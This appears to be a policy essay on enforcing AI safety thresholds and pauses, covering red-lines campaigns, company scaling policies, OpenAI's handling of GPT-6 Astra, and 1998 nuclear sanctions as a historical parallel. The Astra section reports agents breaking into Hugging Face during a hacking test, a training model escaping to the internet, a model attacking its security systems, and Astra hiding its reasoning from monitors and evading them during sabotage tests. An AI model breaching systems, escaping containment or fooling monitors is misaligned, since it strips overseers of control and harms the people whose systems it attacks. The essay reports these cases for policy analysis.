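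Campaigners wanted governments to make the second promise. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society led the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers offered examples, such as a ban on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, but left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. Most of their examples concern how people use AI or what it does, which would leave much dangerous research legal.

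The campaign's signatories came from both the United States and China, and included OpenAI's chief scientist and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. This shows that experts in both countries can support the general idea, but none of them could commit a government to it. By late November 2026, the campaign had not secured the kind of agreement it wanted. CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and some supporters of red lines had begun to look to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

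### Closing a market to unsafe models

Two of those supporters, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, propose a penalty that middle powers could impose themselves. Under their proposal, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if they tested their models before release and accepted independent audits.

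This licensing rule is much milder than the embargoes in the middle-power agreement, and in one respect it is easier to believe. An embargo requires a government to act after a breach, when it may no longer be willing to. Under a licensing rule, a model stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so the penalty stays in place if the government does nothing. The rule also assures companies that they can avoid the penalty by complying, since they can sell a model that passes the tests.

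Suppose a developer earns 100 units of profit a year, a quarter of it in the coalition's markets, and the tests and audits cost 10. It will comply, because losing those markets would cost 25. But if an auditor told it to hold back a model worth 40 units elsewhere, it would earn more by releasing the model and giving up the coalition's markets. A larger coalition would have more influence, but without the United States and China it would still be asking companies to protect the smaller part of their sales at the expense of the larger.

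Restricting market access also does little to control research. A developer that uses its most advanced model only internally, to speed up AI research, does not have to submit that model for approval. The coalition could refuse all of the developer's products until inspectors had seen its laboratory, but businesses and hospitals in member countries would then lose tools they already used. Countries with no comparable local supplier would lose the most and so have the strongest reason to grant exemptions. American companies could also ask Washington to retaliate, as Leicht warned in discussing the EU's rules.

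### Members of a group led by Washington

Several of the states that such a coalition would need have recently aligned themselves more closely with the United States. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States announced in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals and chips that AI needs. The declaration's text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "super intelligence". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the American government now uses this term for AI in general, after an order by Trump.

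The signatories call the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure a "shared endeavor". They plan five working groups on subjects including supply chains, security and policies that favour innovation. The declaration sets no thresholds for AI research, contains no penalties, and does not forbid members to demand safety tests. Its effect on a threshold coalition would come from what the members stand to lose.

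Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the September call. Norway, which helped write the call, had joined Pax Silica in May (Norwegian Government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*, 2026). TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* also lists the Netherlands as a member. India, Japan and South Korea, three of the countries LaForge and Orr were counting on, signed in San Francisco. The group thus includes India, the country most useful for reaching a fifth of the world's population, and the Netherlands and South Korea, whose suppliers give middle powers most of their influence over chips.

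These ties would make it easier to penalise a Chinese developer and much harder to penalise an American one. A member that closed its market to an American model would risk its place in a group that the United States convenes. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. If China's government shares that view, it will have trouble believing a promise from the same states to treat American and Chinese breaches alike.

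### Brakes for two rivals

If middle powers cannot credibly penalise the United States, the superpowers would have to restrain each other. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, argues in *Harvard Kennedy fellow* (2026) that they could do so without trusting each other. In her view, Washington and Beijing need not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, because neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone cause a biological disaster.

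She proposes that the two sides negotiate when to slow down, rather than the general speed of AI development. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified steps. Unlike the September call, this would include research thresholds, which allow an earlier response. But whether safeguards can keep up is a judgement, and two rivals would probably disagree about it unless they had set numerical thresholds for the signs beforehand.

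Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying becomes the rational choice. An example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. A government values a pause by both sides at 10 units and a race between them at zero. Racing while the other side pauses is worth only 5, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, and pausing while the other side races is worth minus 20. Early detection would raise that last value to minus 5 by letting the government resume in time. The last column shows how confident the government must be in a pause by its rival before it will pause too.

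| Arrangement | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| No detection or penalty | 80% |
| A penalty of 10 for racing while the other side pauses | 57% |
| Early detection | 50% |
| Both | 25% |

With both measures, a government could reasonably pause even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. This supports Wagman's claim that cooperation does not require trust. But the result depends on governments placing a low value on winning alone. If a government valued that at 30 units, no amount of confidence in its rival would justify a pause, even with both measures, unless the penalty were at least 20. Wagman's argument assumes that leaders fear the technology more than losing the race. Støre told the *Wall Street Journal* that he hears from the American president that only beating China matters.

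## AI companies' own thresholds and pauses

No government has yet had to respond to a crossed AI threshold, but two AI companies have had to decide what to do about their own thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, both promised in 2023 to stop work on a model that became too dangerous for their safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic made its promise depend on what its competitors do. In September OpenAI declared that a new model had reached the company's highest danger level in cybersecurity, and released the model two days later. A company that makes such a promise is agreeing to hold back its own work, so it is both the signatory and the target of the response.

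### A plan for pausing together

Neither promise obliged any other company to act. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, had proposed a scheme in which all leading developers stop when one of them finds a dangerous capability. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
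3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the danger threshold that stopped it.

During the pause, developers stop training, hold back releases, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. A company cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so participants would have to keep their most advanced models on their own servers.

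Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make developers comply:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
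| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" favours the voluntary version of a joint pause least. It suggests that the version with a mutual auditor is the best compromise between usefulness and feasibility, though it says the law should eventually require pausing. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Letting developers examine each other's models was among the least popular ideas in that survey, which is another reason to prefer an outside auditor.

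An agreement between competitors to stop work may be illegal. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act has a similar effect in the United States. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not experts in this area, suggest that companies could make separate commitments without discussing them, or communicate only through an auditor or regulator. They warn that American courts may not accept the public interest as a defence, and they advise participants not to retaliate against developers that stay out. If they are right, a coalition of companies can't punish outsiders, which is the main tool of the middle-power agreement.

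Contracts are also a weak way to make companies act, because courts often award damages for a broken promise instead of enforcing it. If a pause costs a developer $100 million a week and the contract sets a fine of $500 million, the developer will observe a pause of up to five weeks but pay the fine to escape a longer one. The contract therefore fails for the most serious dangers, which take longest to fix. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue.

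Some participants might trigger a pause in bad faith. A leading developer could declare a failed test to hold up its competitors, and a trailing one might want a pause to catch up. Aambø's voting model leaves out such false alarms. Open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers would make them riskier to raise. Developers could also cheat to avoid a pause by training models to pass the tests. And if they spend a pause improving their methods on smaller models, capabilities may jump when it ends.

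The scheme leaves open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett treat the danger threshold as among the most important and difficult parts of the plan. Setting it too low would stop the whole industry unnecessarily, while setting it too high would delay the pause until too late.

### Separate pledges in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to something like the second step of this scheme without the third. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks "intolerable". According to the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks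 below those thresholds. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

The promised response is severe, and the group was broader than most because it included a Chinese signatory. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards, so it can keep its promise by changing what it counts as an intolerable risk. If one company crosses a threshold, the other fifteen don't have to do anything, so the company that stops first bears the whole commercial loss.

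### Anthropic makes its pause conditional

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It set levels of dangerous capability and, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the safeguards needed at each level to keep risk acceptable. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and the pledge applied regardless of what competitors did.

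Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps existing protections against misuse for weapons and adds regular public reports on risk, with some outside review. An appendix on competitors now covers delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The last row below shows what the appendix does not cover.

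| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

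Anthropic may well usually be in the situation that isn't covered, where it lacks strong evidence that all its close competitors have adequate safeguards. If it had three close competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of adequate safeguards, all three would have them only about half the time. Even then, Anthropic might struggle to get strong evidence of this, because competitors have reasons to keep their methods secret.

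Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

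The argument is reasonable for a single company that takes its competitors' behaviour as fixed. But any leading developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use it, and most of them probably do see themselves that way. If they all act on it, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer a general pause to a general race. Anthropic itself calls this a collective action problem and recommends that third parties, ideally backed by governments, judge every frontier developer's safety case.

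Critics focused more on the broken promise than on the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless and ask why anyone else should make the promise if Anthropic cannot. In the company's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors made no similar commitments. However, one critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, a comparison that implies the company could not release itself. In Fearon's terms, the only thing tying Anthropic's hands was the embarrassment of changing its mind, and this proved smaller than the expected disadvantage of pausing alone.

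Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also rewords two of the most serious thresholds. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It now covers AI that can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is easier to test but appears harder to reach.

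The threshold for automated AI research has changed in a similar way. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, rather than twice the 2018–2024 rate. Suppose progress ran at 10 units a year until 2024 and then rose to 15 for other reasons. The old threshold would be 20 units a year and the new one 30. The change is reasonable, because faster progress due to more chips is weak evidence of automation, but Anthropic made it on its own authority while its models were approaching the threshold.

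### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing any that scored critical.

The 2025 version replaced these scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while development continues. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

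OpenAI also changed its definition of Critical, making the threshold easier to reach, the opposite direction to Anthropic's revisions. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, which would be very hard to show. The 2025 version requires only such attacks on many well-protected critical systems. Under both versions, a model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The revision left the company more discretion over what to do once a model reaches the threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the new framework hardly specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

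*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post introducing the new version, says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

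The clause is still milder than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its full requirements unless a competitor has visibly behaved worse, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or behaving well. When nobody knows what the others are doing, OpenAI's requirements therefore apply, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not. The risk with OpenAI's version is that one careless release gives every other company a reason to lower its requirements.

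### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI had to apply its framework within weeks of a serious accident. During a hacking test in July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only a week later and has since deactivated one of the models involved. Another model in development, GPT-6 Astra, played no part in the break-in but proved even better at hacking.

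| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
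| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web file. The model also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

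OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of every task in which Astra acts as an agent. The company announced these measures the day after reaching its preliminary conclusion, without waiting for proof. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This rule sets a clear trigger and accepts some unnecessary pauses to reduce the risk of missing a real problem.

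It is less certain whether OpenAI did what its framework required. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard of protection. In August, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. If those controls were the required standard, a full halt was no longer required. If they were still being written, all work on Astra should arguably have stopped. OpenAI did not formally rate the model Critical until 1 September, when it also declared the safeguards good enough for release, so the obligation to halt never applied to a model it had officially rated Critical.

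*Path to Astra* attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not part of the response to the threshold either. Another incident led to a halt on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network flaw and gained limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI thus stopped more work after accidents, which are harder to dispute, than after the test result its framework had prepared for.

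OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so much depended on the other layers of protection.

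Monitoring was one of the other layers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in it. Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI thought the risk acceptable because Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave without such instructions. The framework did not require an outside auditor to review this judgment, though one might have agreed with it.

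OpenAI also restricted Astra's release. Only a small group of testers received its full hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted a worse product for many paying customers to release it at all. It did not invoke its clause about competitors in any of its posts about Astra.

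### Pledges to slow down together

Nine days after Astra's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated these as new commitments by the companies' leaders.

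Evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would help with the weakest part of Anthropic's current policy. Its promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which it can't easily collect itself. If evaluators trusted by both companies reported that OpenAI had contained the risks of its most capable model, Anthropic would have to meet the same standard or delay. This would depend on what the evaluators could see and whom they could tell. An evaluator who reports only to the host company improves that company's decisions but gives its competitors no assurance.

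Only the second step resembles coordinated pausing, and neither company promised it. If two competitors agreed on how fast to improve their products, they would face the legal problem that Alaga and Schuett described, and would probably need a government to authorise or impose the agreement.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document states a belief that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that companies cannot violate a belief about what they should do. Its author used to negotiate binding agreements for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable,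 and open to monitoring and enforcement, and the accord is none of these. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

Those meetings could eventually produce shared thresholds, and some of the accord's members are well placed to enforce them. Alaga and Schuett suggested that cloud providers could deny computing power to a developer that refused to pause. The members include Google, which rents out computing on a large scale, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. But the accord includes no provision for either company to withhold anything. Since it has no legal force, it presumably wouldn't protect them from competition law if they did.

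The most specific new measures since October have been OpenAI's own. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page. ITHome reports that it can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days later, describes a process that uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for the next stage. It also confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Neither these measures nor the Paris Call, which both companies signed, obliges one company to stop when another crosses a threshold.

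Control Room does make such an obligation more practical. A central switch lets a company comply at once, without the delay and gaps that occur when engineers have to arrange a pause separately for each experiment. At present OpenAI alone decides when to use it.

### What a joint rule would have changed

A joint rule triggered by preliminary findings would have stopped work on similar models at every participating company when OpenAI made its announcement on 7 August. OpenAI needed another 25 days to confirm its finding, so the other companies would have paused for that long on the basis of one company's early tests. If the rule had instead required a confirmed finding, the pause would have begun two days before OpenAI planned to release the model. A two-stage rule might work better, with a short automatic pause after a preliminary finding and a longer one if an auditor confirms it.

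The auditor, not OpenAI, would also have decided when Astra was safe enough. OpenAI could have tested it for longer without worrying that participating competitors would overtake it in the meantime. But those competitors would have been losing money because of another company's model, and would have pressed the auditor to let everyone resume. A joint rule therefore relieves the commercial pressure on the company that found the danger, but gives the others a reason to play the danger down.

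If Anthropic's pledge had been part of a contract with other developers, the company could not have rewritten it alone. This is probably the clearest advantage of a joint rule, since Anthropic abandoned the unconditional version before any model had triggered it. But some revisions are sensible. In 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a prompt for further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need stronger safeguards. If every participant had to approve such a change, the group might be stuck with thresholds that no longer matched the danger. The group could instead let any participant tighten its own thresholds immediately but require a year's notice to loosen them, so that a company that saw a model approaching a threshold could not loosen it in time.

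Conditional promises can also create a deadlock. If two companies each promise to pause once they have strong evidence that the other has paused, they keep their promises whether both pause or both carry on, and neither has a reason to pause first. A joint rule would break the deadlock by naming the event that requires both to pause, and an auditor would save each company from having to investigate the other.

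The rule would still not bind a developer outside the group, which was Anthropic's main worry. But participants would only have to consider the group's lead over the nearest outsider, not their leads over each other. If the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues guessed, a joint American pause of two weeks, the length of OpenAI's, would have used up less than a tenth of that lead. Competition from outsiders is therefore a weak reason to refuse short pauses for fixing security or repeating tests, but a much stronger reason to refuse an open-ended pause, such as one that lasts until someone learns how to control a system more capable than its developers.

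## US sanctions after the 1998 nuclear tests

In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and a US statute required the president to impose sanctions on both. The threshold was very clear, and the sanctions began within days. But much of the economic penalty was gone by the end of the year, even though a penalty written into national law ought to be harder to remove than a promise in a company policy, which Anthropic and OpenAI could soften by publishing a new version.

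### The Glenn Amendment

The statute, Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, is usually called the Glenn Amendment, after Senator John Glenn of Ohio. Congress passed a first version in 1977 and a revised one in 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* gives the text as it stood in May 1998. That text required the president to act once he determined that a "non-nuclear-weapon state," meaning any country that had not exploded a device before 1967, had received or detonated a nuclear explosive device. A device counted if it was designed to release more energy than one pound of TNT, so an announced weapons test clearly qualified.

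The law prescribed seven sanctions:

| Sanction | What became of it |
|---|---|
| End foreign aid, except food and humanitarian aid | The president waived it for some programmes from December 1998 and lifted the rest in September 2001 |
| End arms sales | Lasted until September 2001 |
| End military financing | Lasted until September 2001 |
| Refuse US government credit and guarantees | Congress exempted farm credits in July 1998; the president restored export and investment finance in December |
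| Oppose loans from international lenders, except for humanitarian purposes | The president waived it in December 1998 for Pakistan's rescue loans |
| Forbid American banks to lend to the government | Never took effect |
| Block exports of certain sensitive technology | Lasted, with some easing, until September 2001 |

The president had to impose all of these "forthwith". He could delay once, for 30 days of a congressional session, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. Congress could then use a fast procedure to let him waive them. He could not waive any of them on his own, and the law set no conditions for ending them.

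Congress gave President Reagan no power to waive the sanctions because it distrusted him, although the result looks like a textbook case of tying hands. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, attribute this explanation to Leonard Weiss, a former aide to Senator Glenn. In 1981 Reagan needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and members of Congress suspected that he would overlook a Pakistani test.

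The law's wording still left officials some discretion. It did not define "bank", "loan" or "government", and officials spent the summer of 1998 debating what the lending ban covered. The administration also decided that abstaining in a vote on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan to Pakistan would satisfy its duty to oppose such loans, which was the kind of lenient reading Schelling had warned about.

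### Why both governments tested anyway

India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. President Clinton imposed the sanctions that day, without using the delay. He then tried to stop Pakistan from testing too. He telephoned its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and sent an envoy, Strobe Talbott, to Islamabad. The Americans raised the possibility of providing aid and delivering F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had bought years earlier and never received. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan.

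Both governments had good reason to expect a penalty, since the law had been public for two decades. Pakistan froze all foreign-currency accounts within hours of its first tests, reportedly because it expected sanctions to drive investors away. In India, former president Ramaswamy Venkataraman recalled that a test had been ready in 1983, when he was defence minister, and that the government shelved it because of international pressure. He said the same thing happened in 1995. But neither government could have known exactly what the sanctions would involve, because no president had ever applied the law and Washington did not publish the details until 18 June.

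India's new government had come to office in March after promising to exercise the country's nuclear option. Its prime minister told Clinton that he was worried about China's nuclear weapons and its help to Pakistan. India could also withstand some sanctions, because its $26 billion in foreign reserves covered about six months of imports. Sharif faced a rival that had just tested and a public that wanted Pakistan to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* also cites the rivalry between the two countries and domestic politics.

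Pakistan also had less left to lose. It had lost most American aid in 1990 under another law, the Pressler Amendment, when the president could no longer certify that it had no nuclear device. The United States had withheld the fighters for the same reason. A 1996 law authorised the delivery of about $368 million worth of other embargoed weapons, but most economic aid remained blocked. A country outside the proposed middle-power agreement would likewise have less to lose if it were already under trade restrictions.

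### Who joined, and what it cost

Fourteen countries suspended aid, by Morrow and Carriere's count, but only Japan withheld a large amount. It cancelled development loans worth $1.2 billion to India and suspended $231 million in loans to Pakistan. Germany withheld $168 million from India, Sweden $119 million, and Australia $2.6 million.

The most effective measure was the postponement of new IMF and World Bank loans to India and Pakistan, except for basic human needs. The United States could not have done this alone, because it held less than 18 per cent of the votes in the two institutions. The seven largest industrial democracies together held about 45 per cent, and they postponed the loans with support from Nordic and other countries. Russia also backed this position. The coalition did not extend to trade. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) found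 that no other country had imposed similar controls on sensitive technology, and French and Russian arms makers were reportedly eager to replace American suppliers.

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a trade model to estimate what the full American sanctions would cost if the president reimposed them. The estimates were $320 million for India, $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. India's cost was less than a tenth of one per cent of its annual output. The Indian government put the actual cost in 1998 at about $1.5 billion, still only about a third of one per cent of annual output.

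A trade model does not capture how investors react. Morrow and Carriere found that $4.2 billion less capital flowed into India between April and June 1998 than in the same months of 1997. The Asian financial crisis, fear of war and India's own economic policy all contributed, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop the sanctions caused. But the sanctions did move the stock market, where Indian shares fell almost 10 per cent relative to the rest of Asia just after Washington announced the details, and rose about 12 per cent when the Senate first voted to relax the sanctions. India then raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad, and by October its reserves were above their April level.

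The loan ban stopped only new commitments, and World Bank projects usually pay out over four to eight years, so India kept receiving money from earlier loans. In the year to March 1999, it received only 5 per cent less foreign assistance than the year before. The sanctions would have taken several years to have their full effect, but most of the financial ones lasted about six months.

Pakistan was much more vulnerable than India. It was still waiting for $1.2 billion of an IMF loan, and its reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. The government had expected growth of 6 per cent in the financial year after the tests and later reported 3.1 per cent. The government's freeze on foreign-currency accounts caused part of the damage, because Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home. The Trade Commission thought the effect of the sanctions might have been small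 and noted that Pakistan's economy grew 5.4 per cent in 1998. But that figure is close to the 5.3 per cent that Morrow and Carriere give for the financial year ending in June 1998, which was nearly over when Pakistan tested.

### How Congress took the penalty apart

American wheat growers were the first to win an exemption. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and relied on US government credit guarantees to pay for it. A large Pakistani wheat tender was due to close on 15 July. On 9 July the Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm credits. Clinton signed the law on 14 July, nine weeks after India's first test, and American farmers won the contract.

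In the Trade Commission's model, withholding these credits cost Pakistan about $20 million and benefited the United States by $27 million, because the credits work like an export subsidy. Congress began by removing a sanction that, by that estimate, saved Americans money overall. The growers' losses were concentrated in a few states and tied to a specific date, while the benefit was spread across the country. The full sanctions would have cost about 60 cents per American, but much of that cost fell on a few industries, which gave them a strong reason to lobby.

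Glenn had threatened a filibuster to keep a broader waiver out of the farm bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Senate adopted the waiver in a separate measure on 15 July, while Glenn was away training for a space flight. The waiver became law in October and let the president suspend most of the financial sanctions for a year. Clinton said in November that he would use it, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing.

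Business groups and a growing Indian-American community lobbied for sanctions relief. The community's allies in the House had a caucus of 115 members by mid-1999. Some legislators saw India as a counterweight to China. Officials also feared that economic collapse in Pakistan could strengthen Islamic radicals or tempt the government to sell nuclear technology. These reasons were serious, but most were foreseeable when Congress wrote the law.

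In October 1999 Congress gave the president authority without a time limit to waive all the Glenn sanctions, along with the Pressler Amendment and an older restriction on Pakistan. Pakistan's army had seized power days earlier, but the coup hardly came up in the debate. Clinton kept the restrictions on arms and sensitive technology. President George W. Bush lifted them on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, on the ground that keeping them would not serve national security.

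### Whether automatic penalties fail

The Glenn Amendment came close to the automatic sanctions law suggested earlier as an AI equivalent of a burned bridge. Its trigger worked. Clinton imposed sanctions within two days of each country's first 1998 test, even though his administration found them awkward. But the law bound only the president, so Congress could change it and did so almost immediately.

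Morrow and Carriere recommend keeping the penalty automatic and allowing waivers, if at all, only through a new act of Congress. That would stop a president from quietly dropping the sanctions, but it would not have preserved them in 1998, when Congress itself passed the exemptions. Even a two-thirds requirement would not have stopped a vote of 98 to none. Compensating the wheat growers might have helped more, for the same reason that a coalition needs a fund for members hit by retaliation. An international agreement under which no member could grant exemptions alone would also have made it harder for Congress to vote for them.

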